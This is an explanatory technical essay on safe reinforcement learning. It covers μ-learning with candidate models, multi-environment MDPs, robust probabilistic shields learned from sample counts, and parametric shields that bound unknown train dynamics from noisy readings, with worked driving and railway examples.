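Fulton and Platzer tested μ-learning in two driving simulations. The first returns to adaptive cruise control, but this time an unknown factor p multiplies the acceleration that the software requests:

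`pos′ = vel,   vel′ = p · acc`

Here pos and vel are the relative position and speed of the two cars. If p is 0.8, a request to brake at 5 m/s² produces only 4 m/s². The simulator picked a random p for each episode and kept it constant throughout. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of at most 100 steps each.

Fulton and Platzer built the candidates by combining two updates. One added a parameter p to the equations and produced a controller with a proof, and the other replaced p with specific values. The algorithm then had to find the right value while driving. Since p could change between episodes, the agent would have to start each episode with the full candidate set.

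μ-learning had no safety violations, while justified speculative control (JSC), the single-model method, had 204 more crashes. JSC therefore crashed 204 times, or in about one episode in five if no episode contained more than one crash. μ-learning also earned substantially more reward over the course of training.

Theorem 1 predicts this zero when the candidate set contains an accurate model, and Fulton and Platzer describe their experiments as covering that case. The result is evidence that the software works as intended, but it doesn't show how the method would perform with a value of p that lies between two candidates.

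JSC is also a weak baseline in this test. Its model probably fixes p at 1. If so, in an episode with any other value, almost every change of speed contradicts the model and lifts JSC's restrictions, so JSC would give no protection for much of the episode. In the 2018 experiments, by contrast, the errors were occasional jolts, and JSC's restrictions applied most of the time.

It would be more informative to compare μ-learning with a single cautious controller that always assumes the worst value of p. That controller would also avoid crashes, but without ruling out any models, so the difference in reward would show how much μ-learning gains by ruling them out. For example, if p can be 0.5, 1 or 2, and the car is approaching an obstacle at 10 m/s, the cautious controller always needs a gap of 34.7 metres before accelerating. μ-learning starts with the same gap, but if p is 1, it needs only 25.4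 metres once it has ruled out the other values. Fulton and Platzer don't report this comparison, so their results show that μ-learning beats JSC but leave open whether it would beat the cautious controller.

The test also favours μ-learning because, with perfect sensors, any braking or acceleration reveals p. The agent can divide the change in speed it observes by the change it requested. In the earlier example with three braking rates, only braking was informative. Here the cautious phase may end after a single step, leaving up to 99 steps to benefit from knowing p.

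The software was a research prototype. Its simulator used a conservative discretisation, which approximated continuous motion by separate steps. Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors by hand from ModelPlex's C code into Python, and a mistake in the translation could have invalidated the guarantee without anyone noticing. They point to a verified alternative called VeriPhy. Platzer describes how it turns a proved model into machine code through a chain of further proofs. The resulting program receives commands from an unverified controller, such as a learning agent, and blocks any that fail the monitor.

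### An intersection, then a crosswalk

In the second simulation, a car crosses an intersection that contains another car, then has to avoid a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The pedestrian may stay on the sidewalk indefinitely or step into the crosswalk at some point between its two edges. Fulton and Platzer use this environment to test a version of μ-learning for tasks with several subtasks, each with its own models.

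Ordinary μ-learning would not work here because it never restores a model it has eliminated. Observations at the intersection could eliminate models the car needs at the crosswalk. The new version therefore restores the full candidate set whenever the car finishes a subtask. Fulton and Platzer say the experiment validated this algorithm, but they report no crash counts or rewards for it.

Restoring the set is safe only under a condition. Every state in which a subtask can end must be a safe initial state for every subtask that might follow. If endᵢ describes the states in which subtask i ends, and initⱼ is the initial condition of a model that may apply next, this means proving

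`endᵢ → initⱼ`

for every such pair. Each subtask then counts as a new μ-learning process with a valid start, and Theorem 1 applies to it if the restored set contains a model that is accurate for that subtask.

The condition is easy to violate, because ruling out a model lets the agent enter states in which that model would be dangerous. For example, the car with candidate braking rates of 10, 5 and 2.5 m/s² ruled out 2.5, accelerated twice and was then travelling at 9 m/s, 8.5 metres from the obstacle. If a new subtask begins at that moment because the road ahead is covered in snow, and the true braking rate drops to 2.5, the algorithm restores the 2.5 candidate and the car brakes at once. But it needs 16.2 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 6.2 m/s. To satisfy the condition, the first subtask must not end until the gap exceeds v²/5, so the car has to slow down before it reaches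 the snow.

Restoring the set also discards knowledge that may still be valid. If the road surface is the same on both sides of the intersection, the car has to rule out the weak-brake model again, and until then it keeps the longer gap.

All this depends on the software detecting when a subtask ends. The car can detect the end of an intersection by checking its position against a map. A change in the middle of a subtask doesn't trigger anything, and the models the algorithm has already removed stay removed.

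In the crosswalk example, safety depends heavily on how an engineer writes the candidate models. Suppose there are two, "the pedestrian stays on the sidewalk" and "the pedestrian is crossing". The first sensor reading shows someone on the sidewalk, so the algorithm drops the crossing model and no longer requires the car to be able to stop before the crosswalk. The pedestrian then steps off the kerb when the car is 6 metres away and travelling at 10 m/s. With brakes that deliver 5 m/s², the car needs 10 metres to stop. The new sensor reading also contradicts the remaining model, so no candidates are left and the algorithm permits every action, including acceleration.

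Fulton and Platzer's description of the pedestrian avoids this problem because it allows the pedestrian to step into the crosswalk later. Someone walking along the sidewalk doesn't contradict such a model until they have passed the far edge of the crosswalk. Until then, the car has to be able to stop.

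## Sets of finite-state models: joint safety and models learned from counts

μ-learning checks each action against every surviving model separately. An agent can pass all of these checks, step after step, and still arrive in a state where no action passes.

Suppose a car is parked in a lay-by before a fork in a mountain road. A landslide has destroyed the bridge on one branch, so taking that branch is fatal. It is the left branch in model 1 and the right branch in model 2. If the car leaves the lay-by, it will reach the fork too fast to stop and will have to turn left or right.

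Driving on is safe under model 1, because the car can turn right at the fork, and under model 2, because it can turn left, so both controllers permit it. The models make the same predictions for the road before the fork, so the drive rules out neither. At the fork, model 1's controller permits only "right" and model 2's permits only "left". The agent then has no action that both controllers permit, even though it has followed the rule at every step and both invariants still hold.

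Fulton and Platzer's theorem assumes that a common safe action always exists, which excludes this case. At the fork there is no such action, so staying safe requires looking more than one step ahead.

### A game over states and surviving sets

If the system has finitely many states, an algorithm can look ahead by solving a game over pairs (s, J), where s is the current state and J is the set of surviving models. In each round, the agent picks an action, and then an imaginary opponent picks any model in J and any next state s′ that this model allows. The new surviving set J′ contains the models in J that allow this transition. The agent loses if it ever enters an unsafe state.

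```
W := all pairs (s, J) in which s is safe and J is not empty
repeat until W stops changing:
    remove (s, J) from W if, for every action, some model in J
    allows a next state s′ for which (s′, J′) is not in W
```

W ends up containing the pairs from which the agent can stay safe forever. In each of these pairs, the agent may take any action that cannot lead out of W.

If we add an emergency phone to the lay-by, the car can tell the models apart by calling the operator, who knows which bridge is gone. The operator's answer becomes part of the state.

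| State | Surviving models | Safe under each survivor alone | Permitted by the game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lay-by, before a call | 1, 2 | wait, phone, drive on | wait, phone |
| fork | 1, 2 | none | (pair removed) |
| lay-by, after a call | 1 | wait, phone, drive on | wait, phone, drive on |
| fork | 1 | right | right |

The first round removes the fork with both models surviving, because each turn is fatal under one of them. Driving on from the lay-by before a call would now lead out of W, so the game no longer permits it. The lay-by itself stays in W, since waiting and phoning are both safe. After the call only one model is left and the car can go. (It doesn't have to phone. A car that waits forever has also won.)

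Although the opponent may pick a different model in each round, every play of the game is a run that could happen under a single candidate. The model it picked last has been in the surviving set all along, so that model allows every transition so far.

### Markov decision processes with several environments

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a function p, where p(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, Raskin and Sankur (2014) extended this to several transition functions p₁, …, pₙ, called environments, over the same states and actions. One environment applies throughout, and the agent sees the state but not which environment it is in. The task is to find a single policy that works in all of them. Their example is a course of treatment for two groups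 of patients whom doctors may be unable to tell apart. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) gives an example from robotics, where the environments can represent possible positions of a fixed obstacle.

An environment survives a transition if it gives that transition a probability above zero:

`J′ = { j in J : pⱼ(s, a, s′) > 0 }`

As in μ-learning, the surviving set can shrink but never grow. Whether the agent can stay safe with certainty depends only on which probabilities are zero, so the game above applies unchanged.

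Zero is a strict standard, though. Suppose the operator confuses the two bridges in one call out of five. Either answer is now possible under either model, so no answer contradicts anything, and the game never lets the car leave. Raskin and Sankur call a transition "revealing" if only one environment allows it. For transitions that both allow with different probabilities, d₁ and d₂, they prove that the agent can sample instead:

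`K = 2 ln(1/ε) / (d₂ − d₁)²`

After K samples, the agent guesses wrongly with probability at most ε. If each answer is right 80% of the time, 39 independent samples bring the risk below 0.1%, but no finite number brings it to zero. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, make the same point with a card game in which a player draws repeatedly from a deck and has to say which card it contains twice. More draws make a mistake as unlikely as the player wants, but any finite run can mislead.

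### The number of surviving sets

Raskin and Sankur showed how to decide in polynomial time whether one policy can stay safe with certainty in two environments. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) showed that polynomial time is also enough for any other fixed number of environments. If the number of environments is part of the input, the problem is PSPACE-complete. This means that it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and is at least as hard as every other problem that can be, and known algorithms can take exponential time. Van der Vegt and colleagues had already proved PSPACE-completeness for reaching a target with probability 1.

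| Setting | Can one policy stay safe with certainty? |
| --- | --- |
| One MDP | polynomial time |
| A fixed number of environments | polynomial time |
| Any number of environments | PSPACE-complete |
| Partially observable MDP (parts of the state may be hidden and keep changing) | EXPTIME-complete |

Questions that allow some risk are harder. Raskin and Sankur proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy can meet a given probability of safety in each of just two environments, even if the system never returns to a state it has left. Bordais and Raskin approximate the best probability that one policy can guarantee in every environment. Their method needs exponential space in general, while earlier procedures needed doubly exponential space.

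The difficulty comes from the number of sets. With n candidates there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty surviving sets, which is 7 for three candidates and about a million for twenty. With 1,000 states, twenty candidates give about a billion pairs of a state and a surviving set. Five updates can generate 3,906 candidates in five steps, and the number of subsets of those candidates has 1,176 digits.

An agent may need to remember which of these sets it is in. Van der Vegt and colleagues prove this with a family of problems that have 2n environments. The agent first passes through n random branchings, and each outcome rules out one environment of a pair. It then gets n guesses at the true environment, just enough for the n that remain. If it has forgotten even one of them, it may run out of guesses. With 60 environments, the policy needs over a billion memory states.

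Many problems are much easier than that. The surviving set can shrink at most n − 1 times before a single model is left, so an algorithm can work through one chain of sets at a time and use little memory, although it has to repeat calculations. A state that is safe for a set of models is also safe for every subset, so a program only has to store the largest safe sets. Van der Vegt and colleagues use this in a prototype called PAGE, which beat a general method for partially observable problems on almost all of their benchmarks. The choice of candidates may also limit the number of possible sets. With the three exact braking rates, only one candidate remains after the first braking. The nested candidates "at least 10", "at least 5" and "at least 2.5" can only be ruled out in that order, which gives three possible sets instead of seven.

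### What hybrid systems would need

A car has infinitely many positions and speeds, so no program can list its pairs. The counterpart in dL would be an invariant J_M and a controller ctrl_M for every surviving set M that can arise, with proofs of three properties:

```
J_M → safe
J_M → ⟨ctrl_M⟩ true
J_M → [ctrl_M; plant_m] J_M′      for every model m in M
```

The second formula means that some action is available. In the third, M′ is the set of models in M that fit the transition, so the proof needs a separate case for each possible M′.

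In the fork example, while both models remain possible, the invariant is that the car can still stop before the fork, d > v²/2B, where d is the distance to the fork. The controller must therefore treat the fork as an obstacle until the car has ruled out one model. With the earlier values (A = 2, B = 5, T = 1), this means a car travelling at 10 m/s may accelerate only if the fork is more than 25.4 metres away. Neither model's own invariant contains the stopping condition, so joining the two with "and" does not produce it. Joining the invariants is enough for the three braking rates, because full braking works for every candidate.

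The invariants for single models already exist. Ten candidates can form up to 1,013 sets of two or more models, and an engineer may have to find a new invariant for each set.

Control engineers have studied a closely related problem. Verma and Del Vecchio (2011), in *Safety Control of Hidden Mode Hybrid Systems*, consider hybrid systems whose discrete mode the controller can't see, such as another driver's intention. They replace the hidden mode with an estimate of it, which gives a new hybrid system whose discrete state the controller knows. An algorithm then computes the capture set, the states from which no control can guarantee safety. Verma and Del Vecchio (2010), in *Control of Hybrid Automata with Hidden Modes*, show that the original and translated problems are equivalent under suitable assumptions about how well the controller can detect the mode. The computation of the capture set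 may never finish, so in *Control of Hidden Mode Hybrid Systems* they use a simplified abstraction that lets it finish under weaker conditions. They apply the method to collision avoidance at an intersection.

Other methods use approximations. *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lesser and Oishi, 2014) plans over everything the controller has inferred from noisy observations and computes a conservative estimate of the probability of safety. *Deception Game* (2023) treats a robot's physical state and its beliefs about other agents as one game and trains a policy for it by adversarial reinforcement learning. This scales to larger problems, but the trained policy doesn't come with a proof like those in dL.

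### Ranges learned from counts

All of these methods start from hand-written candidate models. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead learn the set of models from data. They assume a finite set of safety-relevant states and a simulator. They use the simulator to try every action in every state many times, and count how often each next state occurs.

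Each count gives a range for the true probability, called a Clopper-Pearson interval. If the true probability were at the upper end of this range, a count this low or lower would occur with chance τ/2. If it were at the lower end, a count this high or higher would occur with chance τ/2. The range therefore misses the true probability with chance at most τ.

For an outcome that never occurred in N attempts, the upper end is 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N). Suppose a simulated robot steps along a ledge and never falls:

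| Attempts without a fall | Upper end, one range at 95% | Upper end, 1,000 ranges jointly at 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 30.8% | 65.3% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 10.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 1.1% |
| 20,000 | 0.018% | 0.053% |

The last column is the relevant one because the shield's safety guarantee requires every range to contain the true probability. With ψ transitions, the chance that at least one range misses is at most ψτ, so setting τ = 0.05/ψ gives a joint confidence of at least 95%. If a range misses, the guarantee no longer holds, and the agent gets no warning.

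The upper end never reaches zero, so counting alone can't establish that a transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that the designer knows which transitions exist, or that every existing transition has a known minimum probability. If that minimum is 1% and τ is 0.00005, about 1,055 attempts that all have the same outcome are enough to conclude, at that confidence, that no other outcome is possible.

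Together the ranges describe a robust MDP, the family of all MDPs whose probabilities lie within them. "Safe" now means that the probability of a violation stays below a threshold such as 10%, and the shield has to keep the agent safe even in the worst MDP in the family.

### Sharing out the permitted risk

A probability threshold causes a difficulty that strict safety doesn't have, as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example. The agent reaches one of two states, each with probability 50%. Each state has one harmless action and one that always leads to failure, and the permitted risk of failure is 50%. An agent stays within the limit if it would take the bad action in only one of the states, but is certain to fail if it would take it in both. The shield's decision depends only on the state the agent has reached, not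 on what the agent would have done in the other one, so the shield must either block some acceptable policies or allow an unacceptable one. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield of this kind can guarantee the limit without interfering with some safe policies.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by making the agent declare where it plans to take risks. The agent carries a violation budget, which starts at the permitted risk. With each action, it also assigns a new budget to each possible next state. Every state s must receive at least β(s), an upper bound on the risk that remains if the agent acts as safely as it can and the probabilities are as bad as the ranges permit. The shield accepts the choice if the worst-case average of the new budgets is no larger than the current budget. In Heck and colleagues' example, the agent has to declare its plan by giving one state a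 budget of 100% and the other 0%.

Suppose the agent has a risk budget of 10%, and an action may lead to a damaged bridge, where β is 40%, or to firm ground, where β is 0. If the probability of reaching the bridge is between 10% and 30%, the worst-case risk is 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, so the shield blocks the action. More samples may narrow the range to 15–22%. The worst-case risk is then 0.22 × 0.4 = 8.8%, so the shield allows the action, and the agent has a risk budget of about 1.5% for later decisions if it reaches firm ground.

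Because every state has a budget of at least β, an agent that respects the shield always has another acceptable choice. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove this property, called realizability, which the agent at the fork lacked.

Two theorems connect the shield to the real, unknown MDP. The soundness theorem states that if the true probabilities lie in the ranges, every policy that obeys the shield keeps the risk below the threshold. This holds because the shield covers every member of the family, including the real MDP.

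The near-optimality theorem limits how much reward the shield can cost. Let Z be the largest reward or penalty in one step. Compared with any safe policy for the real MDP, some policy that obeys the shield loses at most 2Zε/(1 − γ), where ε is the smallest value, over all numbers of steps T, of

`e + γᵀ + (Tη + b) / (κ + Tη + b)`

Here η is the largest distance between a true probability distribution and one within the ranges, b is the largest error in the estimated minimum risk, and e reflects any inaccuracy in computing β. The safety margin κ measures how far the safest policy's risk stays below the permitted risk. If the shield groups states, the theorem also needs a condition on the grouping. As samples accumulate, η and b tend to 0, so the loss also tends to 0 if the program computes β exactly.

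The bound is weak for realistic amounts of data. With γ = 0.9, κ = 0.05, η = 0.001 and b = e = 0, it is about 8Z, although total reward can only lie between −10Z and 10Z. Even 20,000 samples don't achieve η = 0.001 for a probability near 50%, because the range for a single transition is still about 1.4 percentage points wide. The theorem proves that the loss in reward eventually vanishes, but experiments are needed to measure how large it is before then.

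Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields on two variants of each of three simulated tasks: media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman. They used a joint confidence of 95% and between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Every shield they could construct met the safety threshold. With few samples, the agent earned less reward, and in one Pacman variant the probability ranges were too wide for any shield to exist. With many samples, the agent's reward came close to what it earned with a shield built from the true probabilities. With a shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact, the agent often earned good rewards but frequently missed the safety threshold at small and moderate sample sizes.

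That last comparison is the most useful result because it shows what the ranges add. The safety measurements are coarse, so the case for safety depends mainly on the soundness theorem. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds, and 15 episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of 22%.

### Learning the ranges while acting

A real robot has to stay safe while it collects data, whereas a simulated one can fall off a ledge 20,000 times. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines data collection, shielding and learning in one loop. The designer knows which transitions exist but not how likely they are. The agent learns by Q-learning, and every 1,000 episodes a program re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield.

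The shield normally permits an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it permits those within one percentage point of the safest. This fallback ensures that the agent always has a permitted action, but it means the 95% isn't a guarantee. The shield also doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken, so the risk over a whole episode can exceed 5% even if every action meets the threshold.

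Brorholt and colleagues compare three ways of estimating the probabilities. One produces single numbers. Another produces ranges with a statistical guarantee by adding √(ln(2/δ)/2N) to the observed frequency and subtracting it, where N is the number of attempts and δ is the permitted chance of error for one transition. Their default method starts from a guessed range and gives it the weight of a few imaginary observations. Suppose an outcome occurs in 10 of 40 attempts. With δ = 0.0001, the guaranteed range runs from almost 0 to 60%. The default method gives 22–38% if it starts from a guess of 10–90% with the weight of ten observations. It learns much faster but doesn't guarantee that the range contains the true probability.

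When an action's risk is estimated as a range, a shield can use either the upper or the lower end. If the range is 10–30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10% and permits it.

In most of the five test environments, the default robust shield led to about as few violations during training as a shield built from the true probabilities. In one environment, where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the final policy failed in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and in 3.9% with the default shield. But in an aircraft collision-avoidance task, robust estimates did not give the safest policies, and the final policy with the default shield was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes.

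Brorholt and colleagues trace this to early experience. The agent first finds a mediocre route and uses it often, which narrows the ranges along it. A better route that it has hardly tried keeps wide ranges, so its worst-case risk looks high. Suppose the familiar route has an estimated risk of 7–9%, and the other has a true risk of 2% but an estimate of 0–40%. The robust shield compares the upper bounds, 9% and 40%, and confines the agent to the familiar route. An optimistic shield compares the lower bounds, 7% and 0%, and lets the agent learn more about the other route.

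The effect of the update interval fits this explanation. Each pair of entries gives the final policy's reward and its share of unsafe episodes, averaged over 100 runs:

| Episodes between shield updates | Aircraft | Gravity well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 14.94, 12.9% | −2.32, 0.0% |
| 500 | 14.99, 10.5% | 2.95, 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 14.89, 8.3% | 8.27, 3.9% |
| 1,500 | 14.81, 7.8% | 11.02, 3.5% |
| 2,000 | 14.72, 7.0% | 12.92, 8.2% |

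No single update interval suited both tasks. In the aircraft task, earlier and more frequent updates made the final policy less safe, as one would expect if the updates fix the agent on its first route. In the gravity-well task, early updates kept the agent safe, but it earned almost no reward.

To escape such traps, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and pick any action at random. The shield therefore no longer covers every action during training, but without these random steps the agent stopped exploring once it had one acceptable route, and it missed better ones in two environments. μ-learning never gives up protection during training to explore, so it may never rule out some of its candidate models.

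The fork reappears in a task where the agent chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but carries a small risk at every step. When the shield checked at most 75 steps ahead, the agent took the risky road, and 40.1% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. When it checked 100 steps ahead, no episodes were unsafe, and the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

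### One contradiction or many counts

μ-learning can discard a candidate after a single observation, and if its assumptions hold, the resulting safety is certain. Ranges need repetition. Halving the width of a range around a moderate probability takes about four times as many samples, and the outcome is a limit on risk that holds with, say, 95% confidence. In return, ranges can use evidence that contradicts nothing. The operator who is wrong in one call out of five never eliminates a model, but the calls still count.

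A single false alarm can permanently remove the accurate candidate. An unlucky streak of observations can also push a range away from the true probability, but later observations can correct it because Brorholt and colleagues recompute their estimates from all the data.

A set of candidate models can preserve links between uncertainties that separate ranges lose. At the fork, each candidate model has exactly one destroyed bridge, so a phone call reporting that the left bridge is destroyed also shows that the right one is intact. With separate ranges for the two branches, the worst case has both bridges down, which neither candidate allows, and the only way to narrow the range for a branch is to drive along it. Raskin and Sankur make the same criticism of methods that let the uncertain probabilities vary independently at each step. These methods don't use what the agent has learned on the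 way, so their results tend to be too pessimistic.

Ranges also work badly when the environment changes. Suppose a car's brakes lock in 10 of 1,000 attempts on dry roads. Then it rains, and they lock in 10 of the next 100. The combined count is 20 in 1,100, which gives a 95% range of roughly 1.1% to 2.8%, while the current rate is about 10%. Counts always produce a range, even when it is misleading. μ-learning can also fail in this situation, but it may run out of candidates, which is a sign that something is wrong.

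Counting also requires the agent to return to the same state many times. A car whose position and speed are real numbers almost never does, so an engineer has to group its states into cells or, as Feng and colleagues do, estimate a few unknown quantities in the equations of motion.

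## Parametric shields: a continuous range of models and noisy measurements

When the true braking rate lies between two of μ-learning's candidates, the algorithm drops both. Feng and colleagues avoid this by replacing the list of candidates with a single model in which the unknown quantity remains a symbol. The controller uses upper and lower bounds on the unknown instead of its exact value, and a program tightens those bounds as measurements arrive. One proof in dL then covers every value the unknown might have.

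### A train that doesn't respond exactly as commanded

A train has to stop before position e, the end of the track it has permission to enter. In each control cycle its software commands an acceleration u between −B (full braking) and A. The train's actual acceleration is

`a = θu + φ`

Here θ measures how strongly the train responds to commands, and φ is a constant push, such as from a tailwind. The software is given neither value. Fulton and Platzer's cruise-control test had an unknown factor in the same place as θ, but their method needed a separate candidate model for each value.

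The controller uses three bounds: θ_lo ≤ θ, θ_hi ≥ θ and φ_hi ≥ φ. It needs no lower bound on φ, since unexpected drag only helps the train stop. Full braking is certain to slow the train at a rate of at least

`b = θ_lo·B − φ_hi`

This guaranteed braking rate takes the place of the known braking rate in the earlier car program. A command u to accelerate produces at most a_hi = θ_hi·u + φ_hi, so the controller permits it only if

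`x + vT + a_hi·T²/2 + (v + a_hi·T)²/2b ≤ e`

The invariant is that b is positive and x + v²/2b ≤ e, which means that the train can stop in time even with the weakest brakes the bounds allow. With A = 2, B = 5 and T = 1, these are the distances a train travelling at 10 m/s needs before it may command full acceleration:

| Bounds on θ | Upper bound on φ | Guaranteed braking (m/s²) | Distance needed (m) |
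| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 77.3 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 35.2 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 29.1 |
| exactly 1 | 0 | 5 | 25.4 |

The paper applies this test to every command from −B to A, but using θ_hi is cautious only when u is positive. For a braking command, it means assuming the strongest possible response. Suppose θ may be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, φ_hi is 0, and the train is 20 metres from e at 10 m/s. The software proposes u = −2. The printed test permits this command because, if the train slows at 3 m/s², it needs only 18.3 metres to stop. If θ is really 0.5, the train slows at 1 m/s². A second later it is 10.5 metres from e at 9 m/s and needs 16.2 metres to stop, so it passes e at about 5 m/s. Using θ_lo for braking commands fixes this. The paper's example only illustrates the method and isn't among the case studies that Feng and colleagues proved in KeYmaera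 X. The prover would have rejected it because the test doesn't preserve the invariant.

### Why bounds may only tighten

The invariant contains the bounds, so a new bound changes the condition that the train must satisfy. Feng and colleagues therefore require a proof that tightening a bound never makes the invariant false. This is easy to prove for the train, because tighter bounds can only raise b, and a higher b shortens the stopping distance.

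A best estimate can't replace a bound, because new readings can move it in either direction. Suppose the train is 10.5 metres from e at 10 m/s, and the software estimates its braking rate at 5 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 10 metres. If the next reading lowers the estimate to 4 m/s², the stopping distance becomes 12.5 metres, and no permitted action can stop the train before e. The program therefore adopts a new bound only if it is tighter than the old one, much as μ-learning only removes models.

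The engineer also has to prove that some action is always available:

`assumptions and bounds and invariant → ⟨ctrl⟩ true`

μ-learning's safety theorem only assumes this, and at the mountain fork it was false. A finite set of candidates may also need a separate invariant for every surviving set, whereas a parametric proof needs only one formula containing the bounds.

### A slope that changes along the track

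An unknown can also be a whole function. In a second train example, the brakes are known but the track's slope isn't:

`v′ = a + f(x)`

The function f gives the acceleration that gravity adds at position x, which is positive on a downhill stretch. The engineer supplies two limits. One is a number F that f never exceeds. The other is a number k that limits how fast f changes along the track:

`|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ k·|x − y|   for all positions x and y`

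With this second limit, a measurement in one place also bounds f nearby. If f is at most 0.3 m/s² at one point and k is 0.002, then f is at most 0.5 m/s² anywhere within 100 metres of it.

Such a bound goes out of date as the train moves, so the invariant can't use it directly. Instead, the model has an extra variable y. The controller lowers y to the latest bound whenever that bound is smaller, and y then grows at the rate kv. Since f(x) can't grow faster than that, y stays above f(x) throughout the motion.

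To find its stopping distance, the train needs to know the slope ahead, but how much of the track ahead matters depends on the stopping distance. Feng and colleagues break this circle by calculating the distance twice. Take a train at 30 m/s with B = 4, F = 2.5 and k = 0.002, on a stretch where y = 0. In the worst case it brakes at 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 m/s² and stops within 300 metres. Over 300 metres, f can rise to at most 0.6 m/s². The train therefore brakes at 3.4 m/s² or better and stops within 132 metres. (The same argument applied to those 132 metres would give 120, but the invariant uses it only once.)

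### From noisy readings to a bound

A reading of the slope isn't exact. In the model, reading number i is

`ωᵢ = f(xᵢ) − ηᵢ`

where the noise ηᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, independently of all other readings. Combining this with the limit on how fast f changes gives, for the train's current position x,

`f(x) ≤ ωᵢ + k·|x − xᵢ| + ηᵢ`

Every term on the right is available to the train except ηᵢ, which can still be bounded with high probability. Let z be the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability ε. For ε = 10⁻⁸, z is about 5.6. Replacing ηᵢ with σz gives a bound that is false with probability at most ε.

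With a noisy sensor this is a very loose bound, so the train combines several readings. It gives each one a weight λᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the inequalities. The weighted noise is again normal, with standard deviation σ·√(Σλᵢ²). With probability at least 1 − ε, therefore, f(x) is at most

`Σ λᵢ·(ωᵢ + k·|x − xᵢ|) + σ·z·√(Σ λᵢ²)`

Choosing the weights involves a trade-off between the two terms. To keep the distances in the first term small, the train should rely on its nearest reading. The second term is smallest, at σz/√n, when all n readings have equal weight, but then older readings from further back count as much as recent ones.

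Suppose the train travels at 30 m/s and takes a reading every second, with σ = 0.1 m/s² and k = 0.0005. It averages the last ten readings, the newest taken at its current position. On average, the readings were taken 135 metres from that position, which adds 0.07 m/s² to the bound on f. The noise adds 0.1 × 5.6/√10 = 0.18 m/s². If the readings average 0.3 m/s², then f is at most about 0.55 m/s² at the train's position. With B and F as before, this bound reduces the calculated stopping distance from 300 metres to 136.

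The best number of readings depends on the track and the sensor. The table gives the total margin, in m/s², that the train must add to the average reading. The outer columns use the values of k and σ from one of the case studies.

| Readings averaged | k = 0.002, σ = 0.001 | k = 0.0005, σ = 0.1 | k = 0.00001, σ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
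| 20 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 1.47 | 0.45 | 0.8 |

For the train with unknown θ and φ, the same method works on pairs of readings. Two acceleration readings taken under different commands differ by θ times the difference between the commands, plus noise. With σ = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁸ for each bound, a single pair at u = 2 and u = −5 determines θ to within 0.11. If the two commands differ by only 1 m/s², the margin is 0.79, so large changes of command are more useful for estimating θ. A reading taken while coasting (u = 0) gives an estimate of φ without knowing θ.

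### The safety budget

Each bound that the program derives from noisy readings has some chance ε of being false. The engineer sets a limit on the total of these chances, called the safety budget, and the program subtracts ε from it for each new bound. The program skips any update that would exceed the remaining budget. Carrying an old bound over to a nearby position doesn't reduce the budget, because it needs no new readings.

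If the noise is normally distributed, dividing the allowed error probability among many updates widens the noise margins only slightly. A single update that uses the full 10⁻⁷ needs a margin of z = 5.2 standard deviations. If a hundred updates each use a hundredth of that probability, each needs z = 6.0, which is about 15% wider.

An *inference policy* determines when to update a bound, how much budget to use and how to weight the readings. It can be fixed or learned, and it can't make the system unsafe as long as it satisfies two restrictions.

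The inference policy must choose which readings to use without access to the measured values, though it may use where and when the train took each reading. Suppose the train has ten readings from the same spot. With access to the values, the policy could compute a bound from each, keep the lowest and count its probability of error as only ε. But the lowest bound is false if *any* of the ten is too low, which happens with probability close to 10ε. Feng and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, in which a researcher runs many analyses and reports the one that worked.

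The policy also must not reuse a reading in a later control cycle. Even if it never sees the reading's value, the train's speed could still help it select readings by their values. Suppose a reading is too low. The bound drops, the shield lets the train accelerate, and the policy sees that the train is going faster than it otherwise would. It can then guess that the reading was favourable and use it again. If the train had been forced to brake, the policy could have left that reading out. Within one cycle, several bounds may share a reading, because the policy makes all its choices before any value has affected the train.

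The agent can see the current bounds, which do reveal something about past readings. This is harmless because those readings are already used up.

### The safety theorem

The theorem covers what Feng and colleagues call a compatible environment. In such an environment, the model is accurate, in the same sense as for JSC, for some fixed value of the unknowns, and the measurements have the noise distribution the engineer specified. If the starting bounds are true and the start state satisfies the invariant, then with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the whole safety budget, every state the agent ever reaches is safe.

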